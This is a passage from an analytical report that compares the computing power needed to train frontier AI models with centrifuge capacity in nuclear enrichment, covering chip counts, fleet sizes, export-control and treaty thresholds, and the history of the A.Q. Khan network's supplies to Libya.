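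K3 is a far better model than GPT-4, although their estimated training compute is similar, because training methods improved in the three years between them. By the chip formula, a 90-day K3-scale run at 40 percent utilization takes about 7,800 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic or 3,900 in 8-bit.

### Trading chips for time

Cunningham also works out how long K3's run would take on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, a chip due in late 2026. A fleet of 50,000 would need about 49 days, or between 33 and 146 depending on utilization and lost time. About 27,000 chips would take 90 days, and about 81,000 would take 30. Each of these combinations comes to about 2.4 million chip-days. A fleet of 50,000 Nvidia GB300s could in theory finish in about five days.

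A state with few centrifuges can compensate by running them for as long as it likes, because a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes the same separative work next year as this year. An AI developer with few chips can usefully extend a training run only so far, because chips and training methods keep improving, and a rival that starts later with better ones can finish first.

Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, and that the computing a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. Together these multiply what a budget can achieve by about four a year. Suppose that a developer has to finish by a fixed date. Starting a month earlier gives it one more month of computing, but with older chips and older methods throughout. If progress is steady, the two effects balance at a run of

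1 / ln(3 × 1.35) = 0.715 years

or 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's median. Uncertainty about the two growth rates gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. A longer run is worse than a later start. A run that would take two years from today, for instance, would finish in about 17 months if the developer waited nearly nine months before beginning it.

A developer under export controls may be stuck with the chips it has. In that case only the gain from better algorithms counts, and the same formula gives a limit of about 11 months. The limit also isn't strict, since developers can add new chips partway through a run, but it does set a minimum number of chips. Stretching a run of 10²⁷ FLOP from three months to nine cuts the number of H100s needed from 160,000–325,000 to about 54,000–108,000 and delays the model by six months. Extending the run beyond nine months is a poor way to make up for having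 fewer chips.

### Failures and spares

The chip formula assumes that every chip works all the time. In most large runs, the chips work in step, exchanging results every few seconds or tens of seconds. When one fails, the rest stop until engineers replace the faulty machine and restart the run from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state.

Meta had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours, according to Tom's Hardware. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every 30 minutes, the same figure that *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, gives a higher rate of one every 18 minutes. Restarting takes up to 10 minutes, so the cluster may train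 for only 8 minutes out of every 18, or 44 percent of the time.

One remedy for chip failures is to divide the cluster into groups of several thousand chips, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group stops to recover. In a test with about 98,000 chips, this cut the delay from 10 minutes to 3, which would raise productive time to 80 percent.

The 44 percent figure may be too low for a well-run cluster. On a job with about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At that rate, a 100,000-chip cluster with eight chips to a server would be interrupted about every 50 minutes. Even with the old method, it would be productive 80 percent of the time. Smaller clusters lose much less time. Meta's 32,000-chip job was productive 95 to 97 percent of the time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues,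 2025) reports 97 percent over three months on 9,600 chips.

A cluster that is productive 80 percent of the time needs a quarter more chips to meet the same deadline. This raises the number of H100s needed for Grok 4 in 16-bit arithmetic from 160,000 to 200,000. Follow-the-leader runs on a few thousand chips barely need the correction, so failures widen the gap between the number of chips needed to lead and the number needed to follow.

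Developers also keep spare machines switched on and tested, ready to replace a faulty one. At Meta, finding a replacement without such standbys could take up to five minutes. Wan and colleagues write that at the scale of tens of thousands of chips, nobody has enough spares to swap out every suspect machine, so engineers have to find the faulty one quickly. Silent errors, in which a chip gives wrong answers without reporting a fault, can make this hard. Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by such errors to just seven servers, and some of the investigations took days.

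IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). A buyer that got its chips illegally cannot easily send them back to Nvidia for repair. If it could repair nothing, at those rates it would lose 6 to 14 percent of its hardware during a 90-day run, and between a fifth and nearly half in a year. The real losses would be lower, because a restart or a cheap part fixes many faults. Of the interruptions on Meta's 32,000-chip job, about 23 percent came from the chips' memory and 7 percent from their computing circuits, while others came from disks, cables and software.

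A failed accelerator can halt 100,000 others until someone replaces it, even though it doesn't damage anything around it. Iran's centrifuges also broke often, but the rest of the plant kept enriching even when one wrecked its neighbors.

### What the final run leaves out

A final run of 10²⁷ FLOP occupies 160,000 to 325,000 H100s for 90 days, equivalent to 40,000 to 80,000 for a year. Denain and Wu found that final runs took a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing. If a leading developer's final run takes the same share of its research computing, the whole research program needs about 400,000 to 800,000 H100s for a year.

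A company that follows needs much less. Applying a share of 10 to 20 percent, roughly the range for Z.ai and MiniMax, to a K3-scale run gives a research fleet of about 5,000 to 20,000 H100s for a year. Z.ai's actual spending of $216 million is consistent with this, since it would rent about 8,000 to 16,000 chips for a year at the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume. The count is higher on Huawei hardware. Cunningham estimates that a K3-scale program would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year.

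Reinforcement learning is a growing part of this work. After the main phase of training on text, the model attempts large numbers of problems, and software grades its answers and adjusts the parameters to favor the better ones. The chips spend most of their time generating answers, and each FLOP takes more chip time than in the main phase. But many separate copies of the model can generate answers, so a developer can use weaker or more scattered chips for this and keep its best cluster for the main run.

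The size of a final training run can be a poor guide to how much compute a company needs. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, but developing GPT-5 probably took more in total. OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to nearly double in 2025, to about $9 billion.

Serving users takes chips away from research. OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs early in 2025, by You's estimate. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used around half of them for three months, which he told Transformer would have been "pretty irresponsible" because the company needed them for its customers and experiments. If serving users takes as many chips as research does, as it did at OpenAI in 2025, the fleet a developer needs for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP doubles to between 800,000 and 1.6 million H100s.

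A company with less traffic needs fewer chips to serve it. In a leaked transcript of an investors' meeting in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng reportedly said that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he equated to 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. That is about 10,000 H100e. Cunningham thinks such a fleet could plausibly handle DeepSeek's paying traffic, which he estimates at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, and much of its reinforcement learning. His traffic estimate excludes DeepSeek's free chatbot, so the company may need more chips than this.

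### The fleets and the sites

The actual fleets of the five American developers are close to what this arithmetic predicts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives these estimates, in H100e:

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
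| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 |

The evidence behind the rows varies in quality. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into chips using Nvidia's sales, and a second calculation, based on OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, gave almost the same answer, 1.64 million. The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity. For Google and Meta, it is hard to estimate how much of the parent company's computing goes to the AI lab rather than to advertising and other products, and Epoch AI admits that its assumptions are rough.

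All five fleets have probably grown a great deal since. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI expects its capacity to more than triple, which would take it past 5 million H100e by the end of the year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with about $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025. In May it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's first big data center in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 GPUs.

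The second Memphis site is larger still. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates its capacity at 1.11 million H100e, from at least 440,000 Blackwell chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, though Horinger has about a quarter as many chips, with about 112,000 Ascends listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Each Ascend is worth about 0.7 H100e, compared with 2.5 for each Blackwell chip in Memphis.

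Weaker chips also cost more to house and run per unit of computing power. Horinger draws 170 megawatts and cost an estimated $6.4 billion, while Colossus 2 draws 946 megawatts and cost $35.8 billion. Per H100e, Horinger's power draw and cost are both about two and a half times those of Colossus 2.

Horinger's chips do not directly support the 8-bit format that DeepSeek trains in, so a run there would probably use 16-bit arithmetic, at half the speed. At 30 percent utilization and with no interruptions, the site could do a K3-scale run in about 12 days and a Grok 4-scale run in about eight months. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 16 months, well beyond the longest run that is worthwhile. Colossus 2 could do it in 35 days on the same assumptions. Horinger is therefore big enough for a developer following the frontier, but too small by itself for one trying to lead.

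Neither site is used for just one model, though. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Horinger also has only part of China's computing. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026. A developer can also spread a training run over several sites.

### Counts for three aims

A state that only wants to match an older model needs few chips. A run as large as GPT-4's takes about 5,300 H100e for 90 to 100 days. This figure comes from Lee (2025), who calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site, which then had about 370,000 H100e, could do around 70 such runs in that time. Training with DeepSeek-V3's methods takes even fewer chips. Its 2.8 million H800-hours equal about 1,300 chips running for 90 days, fewer machines than the 4,900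 IR-1s that produce enough uranium for one bomb a year.

The table assumes a 90-day final run, without the allowance for failures. The counts for research fleets cover a full year and include the final run, which takes 10 percent of the total for the leader and 10 to 20 percent for the others. All counts are in H100s except DeepSeek-V3's, which are in H800s.

| Aim | Example | Final run | Research fleet | Serving users |
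|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 10²⁷ FLOP, as estimated for early 2026 | 160,000–325,000 | 400,000–800,000 | about as many again |
| Follow closely | Kimi K3 | 4,000–8,000 | 5,000–20,000 | about 10,000 for traffic like DeepSeek's |
| Match a 2023 model | DeepSeek-V3 | 1,300 | 1,600–3,200 | dozens for a few hundred users |
| Match a 2023 model by downloading one | any open-weight model of that level | 0 | 0 | dozens for a few hundred users |

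## Why the required numbers change over time

Physics sets how much enrichment a bomb's uranium needs, so the number of centrifuges required falls only when engineers build better ones. The computing used to train a frontier model has grown about fivefold a year, while the computing needed to reach any given level of ability falls each year, probably to a third or less of the previous year's amount. In three years, a fleet of chips that can train a frontier model today will be far too small to train a new one, but far larger than needed to reproduce today's models.

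### The same work with better centrifuges

Producing 20 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium takes about 3,900 SWU, whether in 1970 or 2030. A bomb designer can reduce that work by using less uranium, and a plant operator can reduce it by leaving more uranium-235 in the waste, but the first states to enrich uranium had the same choices. Only the capacity of each machine has changed. Glaser estimated the annual capacity of centrifuge designs going back to the 1950s, and dividing 3,893 SWU by each estimate gives the number of machines of that design that could produce one weapon's worth of uranium a year.

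| Machine | Period | SWU a year | Machines for one weapon a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zippe (early Soviet design) | 1940s–50s | 0.44 | 8,800 |
| P-1 (Pakistan) | 1960s–70s | 2–3 | 1,300–1,950 |
| P-2 (Pakistan) | 1960s–70s | 5–6 | 650–780 |
| P-4 (Pakistan) | late 1980s | 21 | 190 |
| TC-12 (Urenco, Europe) | 1990s | 40 | 97 |
| TC-21 (Urenco, Europe) | 2000s | 100 | 39 |
| AC100 (United States) | 2000s | 330 | 12 |

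The number of centrifuges needed falls by a factor of 33 to 50 from the P-1 to the TC-21, and by more than 100 from the P-1 to the AC100. The 12 centrifuges in the bottom row are a measure of capacity only. Making weapon-grade uranium takes a cascade of many stages with at least one machine in each, and 12 centrifuges are too few to build such a cascade. The figures for the newest machines are also the least certain, because centrifuge research has been secret since 1960 and Glaser had to work out the capacity of Urenco's later models from company graphs that showed only relative performance.

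The 40-fold improvement took 30 to 40 years, an average of 10 to 13 percent a year, and a state benefits only if it can build the better machines. Iran took about 15 years to get from its first IR-1 cascade to IR-6s in quantity, which cut the number of centrifuges it needed by a factor of eight. An estimate of how many centrifuges a state needs therefore stays valid for years, until the state makes such an upgrade.

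### Growth at the frontier

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At the fivefold rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. Developers achieved this growth by linking more chips, running them for longer and buying better ones. The number of chips has probably contributed most since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

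Growth in training compute may have slowed recently. Compute rose from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 in July 2025 to roughly 10²⁷ in spring 2026, a rate of only about 2.5-fold a year. But both figures are uncertain, so this is weak evidence against a trend that has lasted six years.

Better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed for a given ability. The usual estimate is about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates. Epoch AI found that the requirement halves about every eight months, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed fourfold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated threefold. However, *The Price of Progress* studied the falling price of running models, not of training them, so its agreement with the other two is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

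Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The estimates are uncertain because companies often keep their training compute secret, few benchmarks stay useful long enough to show a trend, and none of the estimates fully captures reinforcement learning and other late stages of training. The article's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to 50-fold.

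For a state trying to catch up, threefold a year may be too low. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* looks at models released between 2023 and 2025. For each score on a benchmark index, it measures how fast the smallest amount of compute used to reach that score fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave nearly 60-fold. Results for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, and its overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to 200-fold. One critic objected that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and that reasoning models shift some of the computing from training to use, but agreed that threefold was too low for catching up.

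DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on most benchmarks with about a sixth of the compute. This crude comparison implies that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell 2.8-fold per year, which is close to the usual estimate. The true rate must be somewhat higher because DeepSeek-V3 was the better model.

Followers get part of this gain from the leaders' work. Epoch AI thinks much of it comes from better data, including text written by larger models. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of a larger model's ability with 3 percent of its training compute, but somebody had to train the larger model first. Some improvements also help more in larger training runs. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient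 at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer with few chips may therefore gain less from a new method than one with many.

Chips improve more slowly than training methods. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But the number of chips needed depends more on each chip's speed than on its price. The GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, has 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, a gain of about 36 percent a year.

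### A three-year example

Suppose that each year from spring 2026 to spring 2029, frontier training compute grows fivefold, the compute needed to match a spring 2026 model falls to a third, and new chips, meaning the best on sale that year, are 36 percent faster than the previous year's. The starting point is a 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, which takes about 160,000 H100s or 64,000 Blackwell chips.

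| Spring | Stay at the frontier (H100e) | New chips | Match the spring 2026 frontier (H100e) | New chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 160,000 | 64,000 | 160,000 | 64,000 |
| 2027 | 800,000 | 240,000 | 53,000 | 16,000 |
| 2028 | 4 million | 870,000 | 18,000 | 3,900 |
| 2029 | 20 million | 3.2 million | 5,900 | 950 |

By 2029, staying at the frontier takes about 3,400 times as many chips as matching the leading model of 2026. There can be no comparable gap for centrifuges, because a bomb requires the same amount of uranium in 2029 as in 2026.

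The numbers in the frontier column are uncertain by a factor of a few. The 2029 requirement would be 400,000 new chips if growth continues at the past year's rate of 2.5-fold, 1.6 million if growth is fourfold a year, and 5.5 million if it is sixfold. Developers could also cut the number of chips by two thirds by lengthening their training runs from three months to nine, but they could do this only once, because nine months is about the longest worthwhile run.

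Supply is unlikely to stop this growth by 2029. Twenty million H100e is about as much AI computing as the whole world had in May 2026, but Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continues, one frontier run's share of the total would rise from 0.8 percent to about 3 percent. As Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out, training runs cannot grow faster than the total supply of chips forever, but at these rates they can keep doing so for several more years. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, when the number in the frontier column would be about 2.7 million.

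Money is a tighter limit. Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5-fold a year. If a run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $1 billion, twice the estimate for Grok 4, its successor in 2029 would cost about $40 billion at that rate, which few companies could afford and few governments would be willing to spend.

The estimates in the column for matching an old model are far less certain. If efficiency improves only twofold a year, matching the spring 2026 frontier in 2029 takes 3,200 new chips. It takes 26 at tenfold and three at 20-fold. The figure of three is hard to believe. Epoch AI raises the same doubt about the past, because tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is six years older but fairly similar in design. The fastest rates probably describe short bursts of catching up, so projecting them over several years would be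 risky. Still, at every estimated rate above twofold, a medium-sized company could meet the requirement.

### Measuring capacity instead

The centrifuges in Glaser's table differ 750-fold in capacity, so a count of centrifuges means little without the model name. AI chips vary less, but enough to make counts misleading. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's 6 million, but they will have only about a twenty-fifth of the computing power of Nvidia's. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and Epoch AI calculates that their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster.

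Counting chips can even make a loss of processing power look like a gain. The H200 and the more powerful B200 use the same scarce memory, and Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s for American buyers. The total number of chips would rise by 25,000, but the United States would lose 1.7 times as much processing power as China gained.

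The nuclear industry settled on SWU because enrichment companies sell separative work, and the number of machines that did it doesn't matter to customers. AI analysts adopted H100-equivalents for a similar reason, to compare fleets of different chips. American regulators took longer to find a measure that exporters could not easily get around. Their October 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections and which it could sell legally in China for about seven months.

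In October 2023, the regulators dropped the connection test and relied on a chip's total processing performance and its performance relative to its size. Nvidia then made the H20, which had about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory. This made it poor for training but good for answering users. The January 2026 rule also limits memory speed.

### What H100-equivalents leave out

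An H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic speed, which often isn't what limits a chip that is answering users. To generate each token, the chip has to fetch the model's active parameters and a record of the conversation from memory. A large model also takes up several chips, which have to exchange results. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and the connections between chips. A GB300 counts as only 2.5 H100-equivalents, but *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that on this index it has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps.

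The world's capacity to run AI agents grew faster than its capacity for arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the growth in arithmetic over the same year at 2.6-fold. The way chips are connected explains part of the difference. Nvidia sells essentially the same chip in groups of 72 and in groups of eight, and on Li's index each chip in the larger group has about 1.9 times the capacity. A benchmark reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* found an even larger gap than Li, with each GB300 running 57.5 agents at once and each H200 running 1.4.

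No single number can replace the H100-equivalent, because a chip's output also depends on how quickly users want their answers. Nexithon Technologies cites a test in which Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system produced about 48,900 tokens a second while handling 1,536 requests at once. Each user got only 32 tokens a second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens a second, but the total fell to about 800. Software and storage also affect output. In another test, a shared store for earlier parts of the conversation raised the output of the same eight chips 3.7-fold.

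H100-equivalents overstate the performance of Huawei's chips mainly in training. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 has about twice the memory of an Ascend 950DT and five times its arithmetic speed. The GB300 answers users about three times as fast, but does eight to ten times as much work in frontier training. The gap is wider in training because Huawei's clusters lose more time to communication delays and failures. A Chinese fleet can therefore be adequate for serving users but much weaker for training than its rating suggests.

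Cunningham's ratios are hard to reconcile with Li's. If a GB300 is worth 25 H100s for agents but only three Ascends, then one Ascend is worth about eight H100s, even though Somala and Bye put its computing speed at half the H100's. The two analysts probably modeled different workloads, with Li's agents putting much more strain on memory and connections. Quoting a ratio between two chips therefore requires naming the task.

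### Numbers in rules and treaties

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to enriching uranium at Natanz with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years. The American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. At 0.8 SWU a year each, the centrifuges could do about 4,050 SWU a year, enough to make 20 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium in just under a year, or the IAEA's significant quantity in 16 months. Iran could also keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to at most 3.67 percent, so it could not shorten that time much by starting with enriched uranium.

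The limit of 5,060 centrifuges worked only because it specified the model. The same number of IR-6s could enrich enough uranium for eight or nine weapons a year, and 5,060 TC-21s could enrich enough for 130. The deal therefore restricted Iran's better machines to small-scale research for most of the ten years. The number would have stayed valid as long as those restrictions held. They ended early for political reasons, after the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

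The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave most countries a national allowance of AI chips through 2027, set at 790 million units of total processing performance, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could get more by agreement with Washington. Close allies were exempt, and China and other countries under an arms embargo got no allowance. The Commerce Department wanted to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and allied countries, and to stop China from getting around the controls through third countries.

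The rule counted performance, so faster chips would not have loosened it, but frontier models would still have needed more compute over time. In 90 days, 50,000 H100s can do about 1.5 to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest runs at the time. Within six months, Grok 4 had used more than that. If frontier compute grew fivefold a year, the allowance would have covered a fifth of a frontier run by January 2026 and less than a hundredth by the end of 2027. Over the same three years, threefold efficiency gains each year would have made it enough for 27 simultaneous runs matching the best models of January 2025. The cap would therefore have become stricter for a country that wanted to lead and looser for one that wanted existing abilities. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced it would withdraw the rule, which it said burdened American firms and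 damaged relations with dozens of countries.

The department's January 2026 rule limited exports of H200-class chips to China to half the volume shipped to American customers. The Institute for Progress estimates that this could allow exports of 787,000 to one million H200s, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could manufacture that year. The limit protects American buyers' supply and isn't tied to any particular level of Chinese ability. Exporters must also certify that their sales will not leave American customers short.

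An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the full allowance could do two to six frontier runs of spring 2026 at once. It was far too large to keep China from training a frontier model that year. If the compute needed for a frontier run grows fivefold a year, the allowance would be barely enough for one run by spring 2027 and too small by 2028. The allowance is also unlikely to grow much, because Nvidia's combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. It is much less useful for running agents, perhaps equivalent to only tens of thousands of GB300s.

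Thresholds in FLOP also go out of date. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the estimate for GPT-4. Less than two years later, Grok 4 used five times the threshold. Kimi K3, also a strong model, used only about a quarter of the threshold. Cunningham prefers Epoch AI's definition, which counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it was released. That definition stays current as training compute grows, but it would make a poor legal threshold because a developer could not be sure in advance whether a run would qualify.

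*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the lowest numbers. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². It would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored site.

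At 40 percent utilization, 16 H100s would take two and a half to five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 9 to 18 days to reach 10²². The chip limit therefore gives the ban a wide margin but does little to enforce the approval requirement. The margin would shrink as training methods improved. If training efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match Kimi K3 within three years, or in about 17 months if efficiency rose tenfold each year.

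Scher and colleagues expect this problem, so their treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms and let its members revise the thresholds. The research restrictions have the same purpose as the Iran deal's limits on better centrifuges, but they would be much harder to enforce because a better training method can spread in a published paper, while a better centrifuge needs workshops and special materials.

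Lowering the thresholds to keep up with better methods makes them harder to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that at low thresholds the search for hidden computers would fail first, while governments could still track new chips and monitor declared sites.

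## What the Khan network supplied

Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network agreed to sell Libya 10,000 centrifuges, about ten times the number needed to enrich enough uranium for one weapon a year. When Libya gave up its weapons program in December 2003, it had no working centrifuges from that order. Smaller deliveries to Iran and North Korea mattered far more. Iran received drawings and about 500 used centrifuges, North Korea received drawings and a few samples, and both countries later built thousands of machines themselves.

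Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who copied centrifuge blueprints in the 1970s while working for Urenco, the European enrichment company. Back in Pakistan, he used the blueprints and his European contacts to build the plant that enriched uranium for the country's first bomb. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes how his organization for importing parts gradually began to export them as well. By the late 1990s, a customer could buy centrifuges, the tools to make more of them and a bomb design from his network.

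The network sold Pakistan's first two centrifuge models, the P-1 and the P-2, which Libya called the L-1 and L-2. The P-1 has a spinning rotor made of aluminum, while the P-2's is maraging steel, an unusually strong alloy that lets the centrifuge spin faster and enrich more uranium.

### Libya's order

Khan first offered to sell Libya centrifuges in January 1984, according to the IAEA's 2008 report on the country. Libya declined because it had too few trained people. In 1991 it acquired some P-1 drawings and parts, but the UN imposed an embargo the next year, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai.

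Libya went back to the network in 1995. Two years later it received 20 assembled P-1s and most of the parts for another 200, but not their rotors or magnets. Libyan engineers started to install cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but had not finished any by April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons.

Two sample P-2s arrived in September 2000. One lacked the coating that protects a centrifuge from corrosive uranium hexafluoride, so it was unfit for enrichment. Libya still ordered 5,000 P-2s and later doubled the order. The network was also to supply the piping, vacuum equipment and other machinery for a complete plant, and a workshop where Libya could make spare and additional centrifuges.

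Albright and Hinderstein estimate in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that the plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for roughly ten weapons a year. Iran Watch's rating for the Iranian version of the P-2 leads to the same estimate, while Glaser's higher rating would raise it to 13 to 15.

The whole deal reportedly cost about $100 million, or at most $10,000 per centrifuge, since the price also covered the rest of the plant and a bomb design. Little of the money went to the network's best-known factory, owned by the Malaysian company Scomi Precision Engineering. The factory made about 15 percent of the components, but Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) valued its contract at about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the time. The rest of the money had to cover the more difficult parts, machine tools, designs and the middlemen's profits.

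### What had arrived by the end of 2003

Libya ordered 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, and parts for them began arriving in large quantities in December 2002. When IAEA inspectors examined the parts in January 2004, they were still in unopened boxes. The shipments included casings and flanges but no rotors or other rotating parts, so Libya could not have assembled even one centrifuge from them.

Counting the network's earlier deliveries hardly changes the result. Libya had 20 complete P-1s and one usable P-2, which together could supply 45 to 66 SWU a year on Glaser's ratings. That is about 0.1 percent of the capacity it had ordered. At that rate, the enrichment for one weapon would take 60 to 90 years, and 21 machines are too few for a cascade that reaches weapon-grade. Even if Libya had found rotors and magnets for all 200 unfinished P-1s, it would then have needed six to nine years of enrichment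 for its first weapon.

Libya was also short of uranium hexafluoride, the form of uranium that centrifuges use. It had discussed buying 20 tonnes from the network but received only about 2 tonnes, which contained less than a third of the natural uranium needed for one weapon. It had more than 2,000 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate, but no plant that could convert it into hexafluoride. The network had trained Libyan staff in subjects such as welding and power systems, but Libya told the IAEA that nobody had given them practical training in assembling or running a centrifuge.

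American intelligence had assessed Libya's equipment accurately, but was less accurate about what Libya could do with it. This mistake is easy to make with centrifuges, because a delivery can look like most of a plant and still be useless without the rotors.

### The BBC China

In the autumn of 2003, American and British intelligence learned that a German-owned ship, the BBC China, would be carrying centrifuge parts from the Persian Gulf to Libya. German officials contacted the owner, and a US Navy ship escorted the vessel to port, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*. Searchers removed five containers in the Italian port of Taranto on October 4.

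The Malaysian police listed nine kinds of aluminum parts from the containers, about 25,400 parts in all. That is roughly 2.5 percent of the million or so parts that 10,000 centrifuges require, but the shipment's 2,208 casings were 22 percent of the casings needed for the order.

The seized shipment was the Malaysian factory's fourth, according to *AQ Khan Redux*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI. The police report describes the contract as a single order sent in four stages. If the first three shipments were about as large, the factory had already shipped casings for about 6,600 machines, and the order was nearly complete when the fourth was seized.

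The search also missed a container of P-2 parts on the same ship. The container reached Libya in March 2004, three months after the government had renounced the program, and Libya reported it to the IAEA. B. S. A. Tahir, the Dubai businessman who organized the network's sales, told Malaysian police that he had arranged a shipment of electrical equipment two weeks after the seizure, and that it also got through. Arms Control Today reported in 2004 that foreign governments had trouble accounting for everything Libya had bought, even with its cooperation.

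Some of the most important equipment never left South Africa, where a company called Tradefin Engineering built the system to feed gas into the centrifuges and withdraw it. The system was designed for 1,000 centrifuges, and the plant could have enriched uranium for several bombs a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. Those figures are inconsistent, because 1,000 P-2s could enrich enough uranium for only about one bomb a year. The larger output fits better with Libya's statement to the IAEA that its engineers had studied a full set of supporting equipment for 10,000 machines during a visit to another African country.

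Albright and Hinderstein thought in 2005 that Libya could have assembled the plant in about four or five years if nobody had exposed the network. That assumes the network would have found someone to make the rotors, which Tradefin had tried and failed to make. Libya's own workshop might have had to make them instead.

### Iran and North Korea

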